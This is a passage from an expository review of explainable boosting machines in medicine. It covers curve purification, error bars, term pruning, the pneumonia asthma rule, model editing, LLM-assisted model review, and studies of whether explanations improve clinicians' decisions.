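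Lengerich and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the cells of a map: equally, by the number of training patients in each, or by a mixture of the two. Equal weights give combinations that never occur, such as an 80 kg newborn, as much influence as common ones. Weighting by patient count reflects the people the hospital treated, but the data may include too few patients to estimate how common rare combinations are. In models of the COMPAS data, the choice of weights clearly changed the size of the effects.

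EBMs suffer less from this problem than ordinary boosted trees with two levels of splits, because the program finishes the curves before it fits the maps. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the EBM's age curve. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, appeared in many of the maps, and its curve changed considerably. Near a level of 50, that curve's shape also depended on the weights, so a hospital that publishes purified curves should state which patients it averaged over. Purified curves can be more jagged than the originals, because some of the noise had been hidden in the maps. Purification also never moves an effect from one feature's curve to another's, so it can't determine how to divide credit between the two temperature columns.

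### What the error bars leave out

An EBM's error bars show only how much each curve varies between bags. If a dataset had two identical temperature columns, cyclic boosting would split the effect about equally between them in every bag. The error bars could then be short even though many other splits would fit just as well. A false jump caused by the training method may also recur in every bag and so look certain.

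The bars can also understate sampling error. Caruana and colleagues called theirs "pseudo-errorbars" and drew them one standard deviation long, instead of using the much smaller standard error of the average, because bagging underestimates the variance of complex models. In the current software, each bag holds back 15% of the patients, so any two bags share most of their data. For a simple average, the standard deviation between such samples is √(0.15/0.85), or about 0.42, times the true standard error. Bars extending that far on either side of the estimate would contain the true value about a third of the time. An EBM's curve is more complicated than an average, so this fraction is only a rough guide, but doctors shouldn't read the bars as 95% confidence intervals.

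Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derived proper confidence intervals for a modified EBM. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to the total, while their main version keeps a running average of the trees. If a feature's true effect is 10 and the learning rate is 1, the average settles at 5, because each new tree then fits the remaining 5. The program doubles the result to recover 10. Averaging makes the curves regular enough for the researchers to prove that, with enough data, the errors follow a normal distribution. A 95% interval is then:

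height of curve ± 1.96 × σ × ‖r‖

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes. The height is a weighted sum of the training patients' outcomes, and ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the height were a plain average of 100 patients' outcomes, each weight would be 0.01 and ‖r‖ would be 0.1. In the modified EBM, the width shrinks with the cube root of the number of patients, so halving it takes about eight times as many patients.

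The proof assumes that:

- the true relationship is additive, with no interactions
- the outcome is numerical, with equally noisy values for everyone
- the true curves have no sudden jumps
- no two features carry nearly the same information
- the program chooses the trees' splits independently of the values in their leaves

A typical clinical EBM predicts a yes-or-no outcome and has dozens of maps, so these intervals don't yet apply to it. The assumption about overlapping features also excludes the cases where curves are hardest to trust.

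In simulations with 1,000 rows, the new 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage, while intervals from retraining a standard EBM on 250 resampled datasets had between 29% and 51%. The comparison was probably unfair to the standard EBM. Its error rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 as the number of features went from 5 to 20, which suggests that most of the error was random noise in the outcomes. If so, the test measured how often the intervals contained individual outcomes, whereas resampling measures only how much the model's prediction varies. The low coverage would then be little evidence about the error bars on the curves.

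The new method also reduced accuracy in these simulations. Its error was 0.66 with 5 features and 1.00 with 20. On three of four real datasets, however, its error was within 4% of the standard EBM's.

### A model with 4,456 terms

Even if every curve were unique and certain, someone would still have to read them all. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, but the readmission model has 4,456. Instead of examining the whole model, Caruana and colleagues presented the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. Measured from the average readmission rate of 8.9%, these terms contributed:

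| Patient | Predicted risk | Total of the six terms | Total of all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | +1.49 | +4.95 |
| 2 | 93% | +1.54 | +4.86 |
| 3 | 9% | +0.20 | −0.02 |

For the first two patients, the six terms account for less than a third of the increase in the score. For the third, all six raise the risk, yet the patient's predicted risk is slightly below average because other terms cancel them out. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction, and say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient. Few doctors have time to read even 100, so in practice they would see a short list of contributions, much like a SHAP explanation, although each number would come directly from the model.

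A feature's effect can be hard to read in a much smaller model too. In a model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven pair maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes giving a feature several curves instead, such as one for working days and one for days off. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heat maps. The new models matched or beat an EBM with maps on more than half of 24 datasets and were less accurate on the rest.

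### Removing terms

Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, shorten an EBM after training with the LASSO, a standard method for removing terms from a model. It gives each term a weight of zero or more and chooses the weights that minimise:

squared error + λ × sum of the weights

A weight of 0.6 shrinks a curve to 60% of its height, and a weight of zero removes it. Raising λ removes more terms.

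They tried this on 1,822 patients with ALS, a progressive nerve disease, and cut an EBM from 379 terms to 19 with little change in its test error. They chose λ using the same test patients they used to measure that error, so the result is somewhat optimistic. They recommend a final check on separate patients.

The shorter model is also less readable than one would expect from its 19 terms. Nine are curves and ten are heat maps, and every map involves the same feature, which concerns when the disease began. The LASSO removed that feature's own curve, so a doctor who wanted to know its effect would have to combine all ten maps. Purifying the maps would probably bring the curve back.

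Sparse models can be less accurate for small groups. On adult income data, Chang and colleagues found that the greedy EBM, which relies on fewer features, had a 5% higher loss than the cyclic EBM overall, but a 19% higher loss for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". On the COMPAS data, removing race from the cyclic EBM raised the loss by 0.1% overall and by 6% for Asian defendants, though the 6% is very uncertain because there were only 31 of them. The same could happen with a rare disease. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 adds little to the total error, so the LASSO may remove its term even if the condition is often fatal. A hospital that shortens its EBM should check separately whether this raises errors for patients with rare conditions.

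### Why a curve is not a causal effect

Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable graphs causally, although the model learns only correlations. They note that adding or removing a column and retraining would change some of the other curves. Suppose smoking adds 1 to a patient's risk score, of which 0.7 comes from lung damage. If the table has no measure of lung function, the smoking term will be about +1. If that measure is added and the model is retrained, the term may fall to about +0.3. Both models can predict well, but a doctor who used the second model's smoking term to estimate the benefit of never having smoked would greatly underestimate it.

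The age curve in the pneumonia model jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. The error bars are fairly narrow around the first jump, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to seek care. The second jump might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 less aggressively, or it might be an artefact of the model. The researchers could not tell whether such details came from overfitting, other variables in the data, something the hospital never recorded or a real change at that age. They suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. This would help to rule out chance, but a jump caused by less aggressive treatment would reappear in every sample, and it would reflect doctors' decisions more than the effects of ageing.

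## Finding and correcting errors in medical models

The main example behind Caruana's case for readable, editable models comes from a pneumonia project in the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for them, safer than a hospital stay. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

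Another program in the project learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked its doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they probably sought care sooner, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes directly to intensive care. The prompt treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had made them low-risk.

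Caruana and colleagues list three ways the researchers could have repaired this one pattern in the neural network: retrain it without the asthma column, retrain it without the patients who had asthma, or record all of those patients as having died. The researchers rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the coefficient and change it to zero or a positive number.

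Changing the asthma effect could not make up for the patients missing from the data. One of the project's datasets covers only inpatients, from 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988 (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*). A model trained on it estimates the risk of dying after admission. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone also needs to know the risk of dying if treated at home, but the dataset includes no patients treated at home.

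### What the graphs showed twenty years later

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on this dataset, which has 46 features and 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The asthma graph showed the same pattern the 1990s team had found. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed similar patterns that the earlier team had not recognised, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Caruana notes that the rule-learning program had produced no rule about chest pain, although the neural network had probably learned that pattern too. Reading a simple model is therefore not a safe way to find out what a more accurate model has learned from the same data.

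Lengerich and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, asthma alone lowers the predicted risk to about 8%, and all three conditions together lower it to about 5%.

The heart-rate graph showed high risk at very low and very high rates, as expected, but no detail between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where most healthy people fall. The researchers checked and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or had not been measured.

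The model could still predict well for patients whose pulse was recorded the same way. But if another hospital entered a normal pulse as 75 instead of 0, the model would use a part of the curve that isn't based on any patients. Editing the curve can't establish what the risk there should be, but the hospital could convert normal rates to 0 before running the model.

### Deleting, redrawing and smoothing a term

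The simplest repair is to delete the asthma term, so that patients with asthma get the same score as otherwise similar patients without it. A reviewer also has to check any interaction terms that include asthma, because deleting the main term leaves them in place. Alternatively, an expert can edit the term to give asthma a positive contribution, such as +0.2.

The data can't show which of these is right, because it doesn't record what would have happened without the extra care. The doctors' explanation doesn't show which is right either. If a doctor sent patients with asthma home, they would lose the benefit of intensive care but keep any benefit of having sought help early.

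For a numerical feature, a program can force the curve to rise throughout a chosen range while changing it as little as possible, a method called isotonic regression. Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and contain 100, 30 and 10 patients. The scores should rise but fall from 0.5 to 0.3, so the program replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of patients:

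(30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.45

The scores are now 0.2, 0.45 and 0.45. If the average had been below 0.2, the program would have merged the first bin as well.

As with other treatment effects, whether to edit the asthma term depends on the model's purpose. An insurer should keep the term unchanged, but it would mislead a doctor deciding which patients to admit.

### Why dropping the column first is not the same

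Caruana advises against dropping the asthma column before training because related columns can take over its effect. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 80 of those 100 wheeze. Another 80 patients wheeze but don't have asthma. In this data, asthma lowers the risk score by 0.5, and wheezing by itself doesn't change it.

A model that has both columns and learns this correctly gives asthma −0.5 and wheezing 0, so deleting the asthma term removes the whole effect. If the analyst drops the asthma column first, the program can only compare patients who wheeze with patients who don't. Half of the 160 who wheeze have scores 0.5 lower than expected, an average of −0.25. Among the 840 others, the average is only −0.01. The model therefore learns that wheezing lowers the score by about 0.24. Compared with a patient who has neither condition, the predictions change by:

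| Patient | Asthma term deleted after training | Asthma column dropped before training |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and wheezing | 0 | −0.24 |
| Wheezing only | 0 | −0.24 |
| Asthma only | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the column leaves about half of the error in place for most patients with asthma and extends it to 80 people who don't have asthma.

Deleting the term afterwards works this well only if training separated the two effects. When two features overlap heavily, boosting may have attributed part of one feature's effect to the other, and deleting the first feature's term leaves that part in the model. A reviewer who deletes the asthma term should therefore recheck the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease.

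### Editing with GAM Changer

InterpretML has included commands for editing terms since version 0.4.4, as Greenwell and colleagues note, but using them requires writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors edit curves in a web browser. Users can select part of a curve and drag, flatten, smooth or delete it, or force it to rise. The tool immediately shows how the edit changes accuracy and which groups of patients it affects. It keeps a history of edits and the reasons for them, and users can undo any edit.

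A physician on the team used GAM Changer to correct a model that predicted whether a child should be treated for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 children. The temperature curve had a peak in risk near 35.6 °C that made no physiological sense, so the physician smoothed it out. The curve also dipped between 39.4 °C and 40 °C, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that it would make children with high fevers look healthier than they were.

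Other edits required more judgement. To remove fluctuations in the curve for fast breathing, the physician forced the curve to rise rather than replacing it with a straight line. A straight line would have erased a plateau that fits children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis. For very low blood pressure, the physician raised the risk even though the most extreme readings were probably errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis.

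The team also edited the pneumonia model. They deleted the asthma term and smoothed the jump between the ages of 86 and 87, where the predicted risk had risen by 4.89 percentage points. The age curve fell after 100, so they raised it to the level for slightly younger patients. This last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. The model then wrongly predicted death for two more patients, which lowered overall accuracy by 2/5,000, or 0.0004. That small loss is weak evidence that the edit is safe, because changing the predictions for 28 patients could not change overall accuracy much.

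In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues examined whether doctors could read a model's curves correctly. But people who agree on what a curve means can still disagree about changing it. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment that gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five of them found this plausible, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one kept the trend, and another wanted to consult finance experts first. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment, but one worried that its users could "just add whatever relationship they want".

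### Whether boosted trees allow the same repairs

A hospital could train boosted trees on the pneumonia data and plot their SHAP values. Lengerich and colleagues report that the asthma, chest pain and lung disease effects appear whichever class of model they use, so boosted trees would probably learn them too. In a SHAP summary plot, most patients with asthma should appear on the low-risk side of the asthma row. That row would give a doctor the same reason to be suspicious as an EBM's graph would.

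Evidence from earthquake engineering supports this. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) compares a random forest, XGBoost and an EBM trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict from five features whether the ground would slide sideways. SHAP plots of the random forest and XGBoost showed that very strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk, which contradicts physics. The EBM had learned the same pattern, and in this case SHAP revealed the error just as the EBM's graphs did.

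Hsiao and colleagues say that post-hoc methods can reveal such patterns but can't correct them. That is true of the explanation, but there are other ways to correct the ensemble. For the asthma pattern, a hospital could:

| Repair to a tree ensemble | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Enter "no asthma" for every new patient | Needs no retraining | May create unlikely patients, such as one without asthma who takes asthma drugs |
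| Retrain without the patients who have asthma | Wheezing can't absorb the effect of asthma | Discards data |
| Retrain with a monotonic constraint, so that asthma can never lower the prediction | Keeps all the patients | Wheezing can absorb the effect, as it does when the column is missing |

The asthma pattern alone is therefore not a strong reason to choose an EBM. The EBM has a clearer advantage when doctors want to make many small corrections, like those in the sepsis model. To remove a dip between 39.4 °C and 40 °C from an ensemble, an analyst could add a fixed amount to the score in that range. But the trees combine temperature with other features, so the depth of the dip may vary between children, and a fixed amount could be too much for some and too little for others.

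### When an edit makes the model worse

Hsiao and colleagues edited their EBM to make it agree with physics. They replaced the curves for shaking and groundwater depth with smooth ones that only rise or only fall, and the curve for distance to the nearest river with a single step. They also changed parts of three maps. On the test sites, accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong.

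The researchers consider this loss acceptable because the model's reasoning now makes physical sense. At one site near a river, where the shaking was strong, the original model correctly predicted no sliding, but the edited model was wrong. They suggest that the original was compensating for a factor missing from the data, such as soil type.

The edits look like a bad trade for anyone who needs to know which ground is safe. Nobody intervenes between the shaking and the outcome, so the test sites are a fair check on the edits, at least for this earthquake. These sites can't show whether the edited model would do better in a place with different soil.

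Doctors can't check the asthma edit this way, because removing a treatment effect should make the test results slightly worse even if the edit is right, and a harmful edit could produce the same small loss. To tell a correct edit from a harmful one, a hospital needs other evidence, such as the outcomes of similar patients who didn't get the extra care, or follow-up after doctors start using the edited model. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but their 2022 paper reports no results from its use on patients.

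### Risk jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues use treatment effects to look for places where care could improve. Suppose patients with a creatinine level near 5 have a 16% risk of death without a certain treatment and an 8% risk with it. If doctors treat everyone above 5 and nobody below, the risk curve will drop by half at 5. The drop suggests that patients just below the threshold might benefit from the same treatment.

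The researchers wrote a program to search an EBM's curves for such places. At each step in a curve, it compares the step with a straight line and calculates which makes the recorded outcomes more likely. It also looks for points where a rising curve starts to fall. They applied this method to MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from one hospital, using three versions that together span three decades:

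| Feature | Pattern in the risk of death | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL | Much weaker in recent data |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 persisted |
| Sodium | Falls above 150 mEq/L, a dangerously high level | Present in all three versions |
| Creatinine | Highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger in the latest version |

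Curves alone would be weak evidence, since Chang and colleagues found that an EBM can show false jumps in risk when the true curve is smooth. Lengerich and colleagues also checked which treatments patients received. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above 150, which fits the fall in risk. The match is looser for creatinine, because use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6, but risk was highest between 3 and 5. The researchers say only prospective studies can establish whether the thresholds cause harm.

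### Errors in how staff record data

Some recording errors can't be fixed by editing a GAM's curve. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3 for an unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully responsive one. Staff often can't score a heavily sedated patient and should record that they couldn't, but *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) explains that they sometimes enter 3 or 15 instead. The GAM's score for 3 then averages over patients in a coma and patients who are only sedated. A doctor may notice that the risk at 3 looks too low, but no single score is right for both groups, so the hospital has to correct the records.

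Caruana recommends giving missing values their own code instead of filling them in before training. In the intensive care records, this would have avoided the sudden drop in risk at 332, which came from filled-in averages.

Caruana also recommends training on every available column, but this can be impractical with few patients. In *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict psychological distress around the time of birth, but had 345 columns for only 288 Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia. They used a random forest to select 31 columns, which researchers and health workers narrowed to 20. The team then trained an EBM on real and artificial records and tested it on real ones.

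The EBM's AUC was 0.934, but this is probably too high, because the team chose the columns before separating the training and test data. Self-blame, loneliness and family pride were among the most influential features. The researchers offer these results as prompts for conversations with mothers, and say that the model needs testing on other groups, under Aboriginal community governance, before any clinical use. The 20 remaining columns could still carry any misleading effect of a discarded one, and a reviewer would find it harder to recognise there.

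### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing dozens of curves and maps takes doctors a lot of time. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving part of the work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4, then a leading model, could read an EBM. The researchers converted each graph into a text list of intervals and scores. The whole pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, but each curve and map is a separate part of the sum, so they could give it one graph at a time.

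GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. GPT-3.5, an older model, read only 3 of the 75 correctly. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for anything surprising in the pneumonia model's creatinine graph, it pointed out that risk fell above about 5 and again above 10.4. It suggested that there might be too few patients at those levels, or that the sickest patients might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. However, one answer about one graph doesn't show how many errors GPT-4 would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

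Bordt and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's descriptions came from the graphs or from its training data. They swapped the scores for men and women in a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. GPT-4 wrote that being male raised the chance of survival, as the altered graph showed, and called this counterintuitive.

In 2024, they thought it was unclear how a language model could get the same degree of access to a black box. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows that it may not need that access. The researchers let a language model query prediction models, including boosted trees and neural networks, that were trained on clinical trial data. The language model could not see inside them. The researchers had planted flaws in 24 of the models and ran the test three times on each. The language model found the flaw in 23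 of the 24 (96%), with the same result in all three runs on each model. A script written for the purpose also found nearly all of the flaws.

This weakens the argument that people need a glass-box model to find errors, though a planted flaw may be easier to recognise than one that arises from medical care. The language model also labelled some relationships as unexpected, and only about one in nine of them held in later patients, twice the rate for randomly chosen pairs of features. Checking later patients can help rule out chance patterns, but it wouldn't have ruled out the asthma rule, because later patients with asthma would probably have received the same care.

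## Whether explanations of either kind improve medical decisions

A hospital could read every curve in its EBM, correct the asthma term and still not know whether doctors treat patients better with the model than without it. Some critics think this question matters more than whether anyone can read or explain the model. They would accept a black box that trials had shown to help patients, and they do not consider readability enough reason to use a model.

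### Medicine's own black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London set out this position in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Both drugs work, and doctors have good reason to use them even without an explanation.

Plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed this was wrong. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. But in one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more lung cancer and died more often than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

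London concludes that where doctors understand causes poorly, they should require demonstrated accuracy instead of explanations. London recommends that developers test a model on several datasets and then compare it with current practice in prospective trials, which follow patients from the time the model comes into use. Hospitals would then use the model only for the tasks it was tested on, and keep checking it. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests, so London wants evidence that readability gives patients some benefit in return.

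That last objection is stronger when the readable model gives up more accuracy. It is weak for most clinical EBMs, because the typical AUC gap between EBMs and boosted trees on yes-or-no outcomes is 0.002. It is stronger for datasets like the maternal health data, where the EBM did much worse than the ensembles.

London also disagrees with Caruana about the asthma case. London points out that treatment affects the recorded outcomes of all patients, not only those with asthma. Correcting the asthma term alone therefore doesn't make the model estimate how patients would fare without care. London adds that a readable model may tempt people to treat its associations as causes, a danger that applies to an EBM's curves at least as much as to a SHAP plot.

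### Explanations that reassure without informing

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to post-hoc explanation in particular. They describe it as fitting a second, simpler model to the black box's predictions and using that model to explain them to the doctor. The simpler model may not work the way the black box does, so the doctor gains only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. The explanation may also change greatly after a tiny change in the input. If the black box makes a mistake, an inaccurate explanation can mislead investigators.

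Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also argued in the same year that rigorous validation should take priority over explanations of individual predictions. But Ghassemi does think explanations can help people audit a system and catch its flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on one of Ghassemi's talks.

Babic and colleagues exempt inherently interpretable models from their main criticism. They accept that complex models may not do much better than interpretable ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as patient records. For some decisions, they prefer a readable model even if it is less accurate. For example, if a hospital has too few dialysis machines, they think fairness may require clear rules, fixed in advance, for who gets one. On tabular data, they are closer to Rudin than to the defenders of explained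 ensembles.

Their description of post-hoc explanation fits LIME better than TreeSHAP, which calculates its values from the ensemble's own trees. But a correctly calculated value can still give false reassurance. For example, a doctor might wrongly take a positive SHAP value for temperature to mean that cooling the patient would lower the predicted risk.

| Argument | Explained tree ensemble | EBM |
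|---|---|---|
| Tested performance matters more than reasons | Applies | Applies |
| Insisting on a readable model may cost accuracy | Does not apply | Applies where the EBM is less accurate |
| The reasons shown may not be the model's reasons | Applies to imitations such as LIME, much less to TreeSHAP | Does not apply |
| People mistake associations for causes | Applies | Applies |
| A plausible account makes people overconfident | Applies | May apply |

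Only experiments on people can settle the last row.

### Visible models and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. In the main comparisons, the researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

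People who could see the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely than people with an eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following them would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants and their adjustments generally made its estimates worse.

The researchers then tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 to the predicted price for the two extra bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients had the information needed to spot the problem, but they corrected the inflated price less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

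Two further experiments suggest why. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the other, participants who were alerted to the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms made better estimates, and the difference between the visible model and the black box essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

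The participants were not experts and the model was not an EBM, so the size of the effect may be quite different for doctors. But the experiments show that showing people how a model actually works can make them less likely to notice its mistakes. A doctor looking at an EBM's contributions for one patient would usually see many more than two numbers. A hospital could reduce the risk by asking for the doctor's own estimate first, hiding the contributions until the doctor requests them, and warning the doctor about unusual patients, which an EBM doesn't do by itself.

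### Data scientists with EBMs and SHAP plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches directly in *Interpreting Interpretability*. The researchers, who included Caruana and other developers of InterpretML, gave some data scientists an additive model from InterpretML, with one curve per feature and no pair maps. They gave others SHAP plots of a LightGBM model. The two models were almost equally accurate at predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year in US census data.

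The researchers had planted faults in the data. They replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Filled-in averages also caused the sudden drop in risk at 332 in the intensive care records. Only four of 11 data scientists noticed the replaced ages. One user of the additive model said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that a column used three different names for federal employees. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

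In a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, users of the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately than SHAP users did, felt more confident that they understood them, and found the task less demanding. Some participants in each group saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. In both groups, participants who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, and those with the additive model were more sceptical than those with SHAP.

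This scepticism had little effect on what people said they would do. Few participants in any group mentioned a specific suspicion, and the doctored charts did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds considered it ready.

The survey is good evidence that people read an additive model's graphs more easily than SHAP plots, but it does little to show that easier reading leads to better decisions. An EBM with dozens of pair maps would also be harder to read than the model in this study. However, the participants were not experts on incomes, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia project knew enough about asthma to suspect the rule was wrong. Data scientists reviewing a hospital's model without doctors would probably miss such a problem.

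### What an explanation adds to a prediction

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

Many studies that report a benefit from explanations, including the Prescience study, can't separate it from the benefit of the prediction. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians estimated whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction and its SHAP values. The share of positive cases they identified rose from 72% to 87%, and their overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They might have improved as much with the predictions alone. The model for this task was a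 logistic regression, which people can read directly, but the study still presented it through a post-hoc explanation.

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare it with the same prediction shown alone. Three studies of clinicians did so:

| Task | Measure | Change with prediction alone | Change with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the age of a fetus from ultrasound | Average error | −7.8 days | −9.2 days |
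| Diagnosing acute respiratory failure | Accuracy | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Diagnosing skin conditions | Accuracy | +25.8% | +17.7% |

In the ultrasound study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians judged 65 images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanations showed parts of earlier scans that resembled the new one. The average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 with the prediction and 14.3 with the explanation added. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but the study had too few participants to detect a modest benefit. Based on the reported averages and their spread, the true effect of adding explanations could plausibly be anywhere from an improvement of about 6.5 days to a worsening of about 4. Some clinicians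 did better with explanations and others did worse, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as their experience, predicted which.

The model alone had an error of 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates. Explanations made them slightly more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model. These clinicians do not normally estimate age by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work.

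The respiratory study was much larger. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations, which were heat maps on chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations, and about as many did not. The explanations added 1.5 percentage points to the benefit of the prediction, a difference that could be due to chance.

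Jabbour and colleagues also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw only these models' predictions and by 9.1 points when they also saw heat maps, a difference that was again not significant. The heat maps therefore gave clinicians little or no protection against the models' errors. This test matters more than the one with the ordinary model, because people often expect explanations to protect patients when a model is wrong.

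The skin study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, involved 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis, while others also saw similar images or an explanation written by a large language model. The figures in the table come from Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which reports that the difference between the physicians' two results was not significant. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* states that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but without a significant difference, this is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds. The written explanations did help physicians judge when they were likely to be right.

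Members of the public were much easier to mislead. When the AI was wrong, its diagnosis alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6%, and adding a written explanation lowered it by 21.1%. The explanations often made them more confident in wrong answers. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own view. This is consistent with the apartment experiment in which people estimated the prices first.

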